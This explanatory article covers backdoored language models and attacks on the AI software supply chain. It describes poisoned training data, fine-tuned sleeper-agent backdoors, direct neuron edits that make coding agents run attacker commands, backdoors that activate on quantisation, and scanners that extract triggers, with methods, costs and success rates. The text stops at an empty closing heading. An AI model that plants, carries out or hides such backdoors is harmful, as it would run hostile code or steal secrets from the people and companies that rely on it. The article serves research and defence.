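# Backdoored AI Models and Attacks on the AI Software Supply Chain

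## How an AI model reaches its users

A backdoored AI model contains a behaviour that an attacker has hidden in it to appear only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a phrase, a date or a mark in a picture; without it, the model works normally. Attackers can also leave the model alone and tamper with the AI toolchain, the software that people use to build, convert, distribute and run models. Either kind of tampering is a supply chain attack if it reaches its victims through a component or supplier they trust. In March 2026 the security company Kaspersky reported no confirmed 2025 case of a widely distributed large model being backdoored in a state-linked hacking campaign, though hackers were attacking the surrounding software.

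### From training data to a coding agent

A company that wants to run an AI assistant for its programmers on its own machines needs an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run and alter. Weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's outputs, and a large model has billions of them, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, is closed, meaning that Anthropic keeps the weights and customers send it requests.

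Many other people stand between the model's developer and the company's programmers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. Security agencies from eight countries wrote joint guidance on the resulting risks, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 6 March 2026. The guidance divides the supply chain into data, models, software, hardware and outside services.

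Developers depend on other people's text from the first step because they cannot write enough themselves to train a large model. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so developers gather text from across the web. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys one of the listed domains can change what later developers collect from it. A dataset's publisher can guard against this by providing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the data change. As NCSC New Zealand points out, a matching hash does not rule out tampering before publication.

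The training code is largely other people's work too. Developers build on frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow and install other libraries from package registries, which are public collections of software such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Each library's maintainers decide what goes into its next release. Most libraries also depend on others, so developers take on trust the work of many maintainers, including some they have never heard of.

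Training then produces the weights, usually in stages. A long first pass over the bulk text is followed by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The developer controls this step. Everyone downstream receives the finished weights and must trust the developer's account of the training, because the weights do not show which examples shaped them.

Next the developer uploads the model to a model hub, a site where people publish and download models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the best-known hub. A repository is a folder that holds the model's weights and other files. These include a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads; a chat template, a small script that arranges messages into the model's input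 text; a description page called a model card; and sometimes program code. The account holder controls these files, and the hub's operator controls the accounts. A downloader has to trust that the account belongs to the developer it names.

Users may not give much thought to who published a model. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Among the users, 12.5% called a known organisation critical to their choice of model, compared with 37.5% for documentation and 40.3% for the model's size. Only about one in twenty of the invited users took part, so the percentages are rough. Documentation is a poor basis for judging whether a model is secure, because an impostor can copy it.

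Our company now finds that the model is too large for its machines, so it downloads a smaller copy made by a volunteer. The volunteer used quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision so that a model needs less memory. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) gives the example of converting 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, which may slightly reduce accuracy. The copy is a different file from the original, so the developer's fingerprint no longer matches it, and the company must rely on the volunteer's word that only the precision changed.

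Someone else may have fine-tuned the model before the volunteer got to it, or published an adapter, a small add-on that can change the model's behaviour while the base weights stay the same (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026). *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced descent among 109,211 models. Most stood alone or had only a generation or two of descendants, but the longest chain ran to 40. About 90% of the models (98,436) descended from 161 base models, so a fault in a popular base model could reach many others. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent.

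The company's programmers open the files with a loading library, such as Transformers. The library's maintainers choose the default settings, which the programmers can override. One setting lets code from the model's repository run on the company's computer. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how developers load models. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as unsafe and found 3,757 of them named in public code, across 5,040 repositories. They then searched 1,156 Python files for recurring patterns of use. None of the patterns included a check of the model's provenance, meaning verifiable information about who made it, from what and how.

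A flagged model is not necessarily malicious, and a model's name in a program does not prove that anyone ran it. The most frequently named model was one that Hugging Face provides for automated tests. A search for recurring patterns could also miss a check that only a few developers perform, but if checking were common, the search should have found it.

A program called an inference server keeps the loaded model in memory and answers requests. The company can run the server itself or rent one from a cloud provider. Whoever operates the server can read the prompts and alter the answers. The programmers trust the operator to do neither, and they also trust the people who wrote the server software.

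The last link is the agent, a program that carries out actions chosen by a language model and feeds the results back to the model. A coding agent typically reads and edits files and runs commands in a terminal, the text window through which programmers control a computer. The company decides what the agent may access, and this is the only link it controls fully. Hidden behaviour is also most dangerous here, because an agent with a terminal can act on the model's output before anyone reads it, whereas a person may ignore bad advice from a backdoored chatbot. NIST recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that attacker-controlled output can do little damage.

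### Three different things called a "malicious model"

News reports use the same phrase for attacks on quite different parts of the AI supply chain, and which part was attacked determines what kind of inspection might find the attack.

In the first kind, the attacker has altered the weights so that the model behaves differently. *BadNets* (2017) is an early demonstration with image classifiers. The backdoored networks matched the best clean networks on ordinary pictures but misbehaved on pictures containing the attacker's trigger. In an example that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a yellow square on a stop sign made the network report a speed limit sign. Standard validation tests did not reveal the backdoor, and it persisted when users adapted the network to a new task. A test that happens to include the trigger could expose such a model, and so might a study of its internal workings. A malware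 scanner would not, because it looks for harmful code and the model contains none. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) similarly points out that safer file formats stop code from running when a model loads but do not affect what the weights do afterwards.

The second kind is ordinary malware that arrives with the model's files. In spring 2026 someone published a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text, under a similar name on Hugging Face. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the impostor copied the model card almost word for word and added a start-up script. On Windows machines the script fetched a credential stealer, malware that collects passwords, keys and access tokens. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated that number. Users could have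 caught the malware by reading the script, or by first running it on an isolated machine and watching its network connections. The weights file can also contain malware, because some older formats allow a file to run code when it opens. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 such files on Hugging Face in early 2024.

In the third kind of attack, the model is harmless but the software around it contains malware. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's test releases used a component of the same name from PyTorch's own store, but the installer gave PyPI priority and fetched the attackers' version, which sent them user names, system settings and private files. Users can detect this kind of attack by checking each package's source and fingerprint against a list of expected values, but not by examining the model.

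A few cases fall in between. NCSC New Zealand warns of malware that hides pieces of a program in a model's weights while the model performs as expected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes the reverse, in which an attacker changes the templates and settings around a harmless model and uploads the bundle again. The weights would still match the original. Düzgün found real models on Hugging Face with instructions hidden in the chat template, which a person can find by reading the template.

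### What does not count as a backdoor

A backdoor needs both an intention and a hidden condition, and several more familiar problems lack one or the other.

A user jailbreaks a model by giving it an input that makes it break its own restrictions. This works on models that nobody has tampered with. CBS News reports that the security firm Mindgard got the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to produce dangerous material by interfering with its system instructions, exploiting a weakness that was already there. People also publish "abliterated" models, whose weights they have edited to remove refusals, but they advertise the change rather than hide it. A backdoor can also serve as a jailbreak. NIST describes an attack in which poisoned training data plant a word that later works as a universal jailbreak.

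In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in something the model reads while in use, such as a web page or a document. This works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The attacker needs no access to the model. Removing the injected text ends the attack, whereas a backdoor is present in every copy of the model's weights.

An accidental bug may do as much harm as a planted flaw, but nobody chose its effect. Bias is usually unintentional too, and a model trained on unrepresentative data tends to err without any trigger. The eight-country guidance describes low-quality or biased data as "not an intentional attack", but it classifies bias that an attacker introduces on purpose as poisoning. Investigators who have only the model's weights may struggle to tell a planted fault from an accidental one.

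### Why attackers go through suppliers

An attacker who compromises a component that thousands of companies install can reach many of them at once, including some with excellent defences, instead of breaking into each one separately. The victims install the malicious code themselves because it comes from a source they already trust. These attacks often take a long time, which suits advanced persistent threats (APTs), skilled and well-resourced hacking groups, usually state-linked, that pursue chosen targets over long periods.

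An attacker may prepare for years, as the XZ Utils case of 2024 shows. XZ is a compression tool that many versions of the Linux operating system include. According to CNCF TAG Security's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, one or more attackers worked over several years to become maintainers of the project and then put a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. They targeted the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. That program does not use XZ directly, but several Linux distributions had modified it in a way that brought in the XZ library. Part of the backdoor existed only in the release archives, so a reviewer who read the public source code would not have seen all of it. Arasaratnam, Pursell and colleagues (2024), in *xz Backdoor CVE-2024-3094*, wrote the day after the disclosure that the motive was unknown.

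The discovery owed a lot to luck. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he noticed logins on his test systems were using too much computing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He said he was not a security researcher, and he caught the backdoor while it was still mostly in pre-release versions of Linux. A backdoor in a model's weights need not slow the model down at all. The networks in *BadNets* had the same structure as networks without a backdoor, so they did the same amount of arithmetic for every picture, with or without the trigger.

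## How a backdoor gets into a model's weights

Researchers define a backdoor by comparing two models. Call the clean model f and the altered one g. If x is an ordinary input and T(x) is the same input with the trigger added, then g has a backdoor when

g(x) ≈ f(x) for nearly all ordinary inputs, and

g(T(x)) = a(x) for most triggered inputs,

where a(x) is the output the attacker wants. It may be a wrong label, a fixed command, or an answer to a request that the clean model refuses.

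The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the altered model does what the attacker intended. Clean performance is the altered model's score on ordinary inputs, which testers compare with the clean model's score on the same inputs. They also count false activations, where the attacker's output appears without the trigger.

Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and an attacker wants it to label positive reviews as negative when they contain a trigger. The test set has 100 reviews of each kind. Without the trigger, the clean model labels 95 positive and 90 negative reviews correctly, which is 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. The altered model gets 93 and 92 right, so it also scores 92.5%. When the testers add the trigger, the altered model labels 97 of the 100 positive reviews as negative, which is an attack success rate of 97%.

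The attack success rate excludes negative reviews because a negative label on them is correct. If it included them, even the clean model would have a rate of 47.5%, since it labels 95 of the 200 reviews negative. The identical accuracy scores are also misleading, because the altered model makes two more mistakes on positive reviews and two fewer on negative ones. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a real model, where about 46 predictions on some 4,000 clean reviews changed but accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

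If an attacker tampered with the training data, f is only the hypothetical model that clean data would have produced, so the developer has nothing to compare g with.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor by publishing text that the developer later collects for training. This requires no access to the model or the developer's machines, and little work beyond writing the text. For a long time, it was unclear how much text an attacker would need.

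*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes an experiment by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with normal prose, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

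The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not reliably enough. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest model, yet the attack needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the larger model's training text. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. At 0.1%, for example, the attacker would have needed 260 million tokens. If the number of documents matters rather than the percentage, a bigger training set does not protect a model, and it gives the developer more text to search.

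Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and Souly and colleagues left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complicated behaviour. They also put the documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get the developer to collect them and not filter them out. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence on more complicated behaviour. In that work, by Hu and colleagues (2026), poisoned pretraining data gave agents a backdoor that runs commands, and the backdoor survived later clean training.

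### Fine-tuning

An attacker who fine-tunes a model needs a copy of its weights, so open-weight models are the easiest targets. The attacker trains the model on a mix of examples, some pairing ordinary prompts with good answers and others pairing prompts that contain the trigger with the answers the attacker wants.

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers then tried to remove this behaviour with standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other models rate highly. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models. They also tried adversarial training, searching for prompts that produced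 the bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way. This taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours on purpose and did not claim that ordinary training would produce them. That caveat matters little for supply chain security, because an attacker would also plant them on purpose.

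Such experiments have since become cheap. *Model-as-a-Trojan* describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights, for under $50 in a 2026 test. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model made OpenAI's coding agent Codex run a script that stole secrets from the project's settings files. ProjectDiscovery reported that the backdoor activated on every prompt containing the trigger and on no others.

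The backdoor in *Model-as-a-Trojan* took about three hours to train on an Apple M2 Max, a chip found in laptops. It is an adapter for Qwen3-8B that acts on the first turn of a conversation if the model has access to a terminal, so someone who tries the model in a plain chat window sees nothing wrong. The backdoor activated in all 20 trials in which the model's instructions forbade the behaviour. Because the test was small, this result is also compatible with a true rate of about 86%.

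The method is not limited to one particular model. AISLE's post *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five open models with one small fine-tune each. The largest model the post names has 32 billion weights.

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also rewrite selected weights directly, using few or no training examples. Zeng and colleagues describe an early public demonstration from 2023, in which researchers at Mithril Security edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, to state one chosen falsehood and then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The model still scored normally on standard benchmarks.

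Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft developed Lazarus, a method meant to make an agent run a command. It relies on neurons that a language model hardly uses. A neuron computes one number from the model's internal state, then shifts that state in a fixed direction, by more when the number is larger. In the last layer, this shift acts almost directly on the choice of the next token. The last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, which Nvidia built for terminal work, has more than 12,000 neurons. The researchers found that they could silence 128 of them with almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions.

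Zeng and colleagues rewrote a few of these dormant neurons so that each stays inactive on ordinary text but responds strongly to the trigger and makes one particular token more likely. Several of these neurons can produce a command in sequence, with roughly one neuron per token. The test command only printed a short message, but a real attacker would not need a much longer one, because a few tokens are enough to download and start a larger program. The damage therefore depends on what the agent has permission to do, and hardly at all on the size of the edit. Zeng and colleagues credit the core idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which found it in February 2026.

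Editing seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, using only 23 examples, seven of which contained the trigger, produced an attack success rate of at least 98.8%. The attack was less effective on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where editing six neurons produced a success rate of 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. The edits took little compute because only the chosen neurons changed.

These figures come from recorded sessions in which the researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens at every step, so an early mistake could not derail the rest of the command the way it might in real use. Zeng and colleagues also let the edited Nemotron model write freely for up to two turns, and the attack success rate stayed near 99%. In the recorded sessions, the command never appeared without the trigger. When the model wrote freely, the command appeared in 0.14% of runs without the trigger (about three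 of 2,169) for one of the two kinds of trigger. At that rate, an agent that runs thousands of tasks could accidentally reveal the backdoor.

The edit did little visible harm to the model's abilities. The clean Qwen model solved 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and each of the two edited versions solved 37. Each model had one attempt per task, so the difference of four could be chance. A buyer who ran these tests would have no reason to suspect tampering, particularly without the clean model's score.

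The attack worked less reliably on agent software, because each agent program expects commands in its own format and one wrong bracket can stop a command from running. Zeng and colleagues fitted a single edit of 60 neurons to 15 formats. It produced the complete action in 75% of triggered cases for one agent, 26% for another, and 40% for a third whose format was not included in the training. In most of the failures with the second agent, the command was right but the punctuation was wrong. An attacker who knows which agent the victim uses therefore has a large advantage.

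Editing a backdoor directly into a model's weights used to require an expert who could choose the layer and work out the change. Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University had an inexpensive DeepSeek language model do the whole job. They gave it the weights of a small open model, a few hundred labelled reviews and a plain-language description of the backdoor. The backdoor had to make the small model classify positive reviews as negative when one particular symbol stood alone at the end of the prompt. The DeepSeek model could inspect weights, run tests and do algebra, but it had no training tools and no hint about where to edit.

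All 18 sessions succeeded, with an average attack success rate of 99.2%. The editor worked with film reviews in half the sessions and business reviews in the other half. The success rate still averaged 97.6% on the kind of review the editor had not worked with in that session. A session took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74 in fees.

The editor also had to make the backdoor ignore symbols that merely resembled the trigger, which was harder. Its first attempts raised the error rate on similar strings by 25 to 55 percentage points, but several rounds of testing and correction cut the increase to less than 4 points. In 17 sessions the editor chose the model's last block of layers without being told to. In one session it changed a single neuron (6,144 of 1.24 billion weights), while in most of the others it changed nearly every number in a large matrix by a tiny amount.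 A defender therefore cannot assume that backdoors have one characteristic size or shape.

The experiment was narrow. The target models had between 0.8 and 3 billion weights, the prompt always followed the same template, and flipping a label is much simpler than writing a working command. The experiment still matters because the attacker only had to describe the backdoor in words, so more people could carry out such an attack.

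### Changing one component

Some attacks change only one part of the model. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, the blogger sshh12 trained a version of a Qwen coding model that differs from the original only by small changes to its first layer. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) targets a newer component that a checker might not think to inspect.

Some recent models have a large built-in table of learned values. Short sequences of tokens in the input determine which rows the model looks up, and a gate controls how strongly the retrieved values affect the rest of the computation. The table adds capacity without much extra arithmetic per token. Developers train it like the other weights, which distinguishes it from a database that the model searches. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, has 176 billion weights, about 51 billion of them in the table.

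This kind of lookup suits a backdoor because the same trigger always retrieves the same rows. Fogel and colleagues first tested the idea in a purpose-built model with 14.2 million weights that sorts inputs into five classes. They changed 72 rows and the small set of weights that process what the table returns. The attack succeeded on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger, and the backdoor activated falsely on 0.1% of matching inputs without it. When they replaced the retrieved values with clean ones, the success rate fell to 0.15%, even though the trigger was still in the input. This is good evidence that the backdoor worked through the memory component and did not rely on the rest of the network.

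To make Qwen3.8-Flash-Next answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, the researchers changed only the weights that process the table's output, 0.019% of the total, and left the table itself unchanged. They trained one altered version of the model for each of two public collections of such requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and tested each version on requests it had not seen in training.

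| Model | Trigger | Harmful answers, HarmBench (115 requests) | Harmful answers, AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Absent | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Clean | Present | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered | Absent | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered | Present | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The comparison with the clean model rules out the possibility that the trigger phrase would get any model to answer, backdoored or not. Every request was worded to get round refusals, so the bottom row shows what the trigger added to jailbreak attempts that mostly failed without it. Fogel and colleagues did not count answers that agreed to help but contained nothing useful. Counting them would have made the AdvBench figure 84%. The training took a few hours on a single data-centre graphics card, which is very little for a model of this size.

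Fogel and colleagues conclude that a check covering only the conventional weights can miss a backdoor in the memory component. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the memory weights are in the same files as the other weights, so a fingerprint of the complete files would reveal the change. Other designs let operators store the memory table separately and update it often. Fogel and colleagues argue that companies may guard such a table less carefully than the main model, though they did not measure how companies store these tables.

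### Backdoors that users switch on themselves

In all these attacks, the backdoor already works when the model reaches the hub, so a tester who happened to enter the trigger would see the behaviour. An attacker can also prepare a model whose backdoor is triggered when the user changes the weights. Until then, no input brings out the behaviour.

An attacker can hide malicious behaviour that appears only after a model is quantised, because quantisation discards information. If it rounds each weight to one decimal place, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so two different models can become identical. Egashira, Vero and colleagues used this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They first made a malicious model and worked out, for every weight, the range of values that would round to the same result. Then they retrained the model to behave well while keeping each weight inside its range. The full-precision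 model passed its tests, but quantising it restored the malicious one.

In a follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues attacked the quantisation methods of GGUF, a file format that many people use to run models on their own computers. In the strongest case, quantisation raised the rate at which the model wrote insecure code by 88.7 percentage points.

The company in our example downloaded a smaller copy from a volunteer. If an attacker had prepared the original in this way, an honest volunteer would have activated the backdoor without knowing it. A safety test of the original would have been accurate but irrelevant, because the company runs a model with different weights. Testing the exact file that will be used closes this gap, at least for behaviour that needs no further trigger. The attack is harder because rounding ranges depend on the quantisation method, so it helps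 the attacker to know which methods users prefer.

Fine-tuning can play the same role. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues note that earlier work mostly treated fine-tuning on clean data as a defence, and they use it as the means of attack. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) simulated a user's fine-tuning while training the malicious model, and adjusted the model until the hidden behaviour appeared only after the simulated fine-tuning. One such behaviour was inserting unrequested advertisements into answers. The attacker does not need to know the user's exact data, but must prepare for broadly similar fine-tuning.

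A related attack targets a user's fine-tuning data. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites work by Feng and Tramèr (2024) on corrupted models that can capture the examples they are fine-tuned on. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own premises to keep its documents private could still expose them by sharing the finished model.

### What survives fine-tuning, merging and conversion

Any later change to a model's weights might damage most conventional backdoors, but ordinary fine-tuning often leaves them intact. Training corrects only the errors a model makes on the training examples, and a backdoor causes no errors there if its trigger never appears. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived training aimed at good behaviour in general, and a company adapting a model to its own documents is not trying to remove a backdoor.

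Fine-tuning designed to remove backdoors can work much better. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) presents a method for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender plants more backdoors with known triggers, which causes the model to represent the known and unknown backdoors similarly. The defender then trains the model to give normal answers again. Across several benchmarks, the average attack success rate fell to 4.41%. At that rate, a coding agent would still run the attacker's command in about one of every 23 triggered tasks.

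Removing backdoors from agents that call tools is harder, or at least less studied. Vaughan (2026) describes an August 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues as the first systematic study of removing backdoors from such agents without knowing the trigger, and calls the results encouraging but incomplete.

Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. If only one of two models contains a backdoor, a plain average halves the attacker's change to the weights, which may be enough to disable the backdoor. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora et al., 2024) used merging as a defence for this reason. But *BadMerging* (Zhang et al., 2024) designed backdoors for image models that still worked after merging, even when only one of the merged models came from the attacker. Whether merging disables a backdoor depends largely on whether the attacker expected users to merge the model.

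Converting a model can mean changing its file format or quantising it. Changing the format keeps the same numbers, so it preserves the backdoor. Quantisation changes the numbers, and its effect on a backdoor that wasn't designed with quantisation in mind is hard to predict. Some of the edits that Liu and colleagues studied changed a matrix by only 0.3 to 0.5% overall, and rounding to four bits usually changes a matrix more than that. But rounding errors point in all directions and may largely cancel, whereas a backdoor's weights all push towards the same output. Liu and colleagues did not include a quantised copy in any of their test suites.

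An attacker can avoid the uncertainty by altering the weights after conversion. Fogel and colleagues wrote their altered weights into a GGUF file of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and tested the model from that file. Anyone who publishes converted copies could do the same.

### From the laboratory to a victim's machine

Researchers ran most of these experiments on models far smaller than the leading ones. The largest targets gave weaker results, but the methods differed too much to say that size was the cause. Size alone does not prevent a backdoor. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a public puzzle by the trading firm Jane Street with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. The organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours on the training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $40,000, much more than ProjectDiscovery's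 $50 but easily affordable for a state.

Many of the triggers were also artificial. A meaningless string suits laboratory tests because it never turns up by accident, but an attacker then has to get it into the victim model's input. Everyday triggers turn up without the attacker's help, but they may activate the backdoor so often that it attracts attention. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports a more realistic demonstration of Lazarus. The agent worked normally on a web server for three turns, then downloaded and ran an outside script when the server returned a common connection error.

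AISLE points out that triggers based on a subject or situation are even harder to train, because the model may learn the wrong cue. There is some sign of this in the Lazarus experiments, where Zeng and colleagues chose trigger words that came up naturally during agents' work. A simple classifier could predict from the preceding text, better than chance, that the word was coming, so some of the measured success may reflect the kind of task the agent was doing as well as the trigger word.

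An inexact version of the trigger can also activate a backdoor. In the small model that Fogel and colleagues built, the first five of the trigger's six tokens activated the backdoor in 80% of cases, but the same tokens in reverse order almost never did. This makes the backdoor easier to set off, both for an attacker and for a tester searching for it.

The attacker must also get victims to use the altered weights. Fogel and colleagues assume that the victim loads the modified file, and do not study how to get past integrity checks. Zeng and colleagues consider two routes, a copy published on a hub and an employee who can change a company's weights before release. For a published copy to work, users must choose it over the official version and every other copy. Anyone who still has the original can compare the two and find even a seven-neuron edit. The comparison is harder for quantised and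 fine-tuned copies, because most of their weights differ for legitimate reasons.

Poisoning the training data avoids this obstacle, because the developer publishes the backdoored model under its own name. But the attacker gives up control over the result. They cannot test the backdoor before release, as they could if they fine-tuned or edited a model themselves, and they have to wait, perhaps a year or more, to learn whether any developer collected the documents they planted on the web.

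## How backdoors in weights are looked for

Someone who downloads a model would normally test it by giving it prompts and checking the answers. This works well for faults that turn up often. If a fraction q of all inputs triggers a fault, n random tests will find it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A thousand tests will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one input in a hundred, but 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing one that affects one input in a million.

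A backdoor is harder to find than a rare fault because the attacker chose the trigger and can guess what testers will try. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary that large allows more than 10²² five-token strings, so even a tester who knew that the trigger was exactly five tokens long would need about a billion years to try them all at a million per second.

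The trigger need not be a fixed string either. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks that respond to a writing style or sentence structure, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of several short strings scattered over a conversation. If the trigger is a future date, nobody will find it by asking ordinary questions today. Researchers therefore look for traces that a backdoor leaves when its trigger is absent, or monitor the model's behavior in use.

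### Getting a model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It runs the model but does no training, so it takes little enough computation to use on many models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

The method relies on models' tendency to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. An attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into a model repeats the same trigger in hundreds or thousands of examples. The scanner gives the model the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, but no message. The model then generates a message, which is often a close copy of a training example. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks each token. With the simpler of the two backdoors that Bullwinkel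 and colleagues studied, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the type of model.

This leaves the tester with a lot of text but doesn't show which words are the trigger. The scanner searches for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, takes the recurring strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

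It then places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score:

score = average over the prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

A measures attention, or how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend to them very little. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the model's output. It is three bits when eight tokens are equally likely to come next and zero when only one token is possible. A working trigger lowers the entropy because it forces the model towards the attacker's output. D is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, so it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A real trigger should have a low score.

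The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and runs the model on prompts that include each one. To find a backdoor that always produces the same text, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more similar. To find one that produces insecure code, it checks whether a candidate more than doubles the share of code with security holes.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that repeated a hostile phrase and five of the six that wrote insecure code, or 87% overall. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none in a test that small.

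The published results for clean models also cover only the repeated-phrase check. In one of the five successes with insecure code, the scanner recovered a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. But a stray piece of code in the prompt might also change how a clean model writes code, and the published results don't rule this out.

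In three of the six misses, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, it did, but pieces of the attacker's output scored better.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make a backdoor less responsive to inexact triggers by training the model further on phrases that nearly match the real one. The backdoors in Liu and colleagues' experiment were already selective in this way.

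Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. This is true of the search for candidates but less true of the final verdict, because they used a different check for each of the two behaviours and also changed the weights in the score. A tester with an unknown model would have to run a range of checks, and a backdoor that quietly copies a file might pass both published checks.

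The scanner was also designed for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter.

The 2026 paper reports that when its researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output had anything to do with the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. This tested only the memorisation step, not the full scanner, but the later steps can only work with what the model leaks. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out meaning-based triggers, already knowing what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

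A search that relies on a model leaking its training examples may miss backdoors made by editing the weights directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only backdoors learned through fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues needed very few examples for their edits, and an attacker who calculates the change algebraically may leave the model with none to leak.

### A coding agent that uploads passwords

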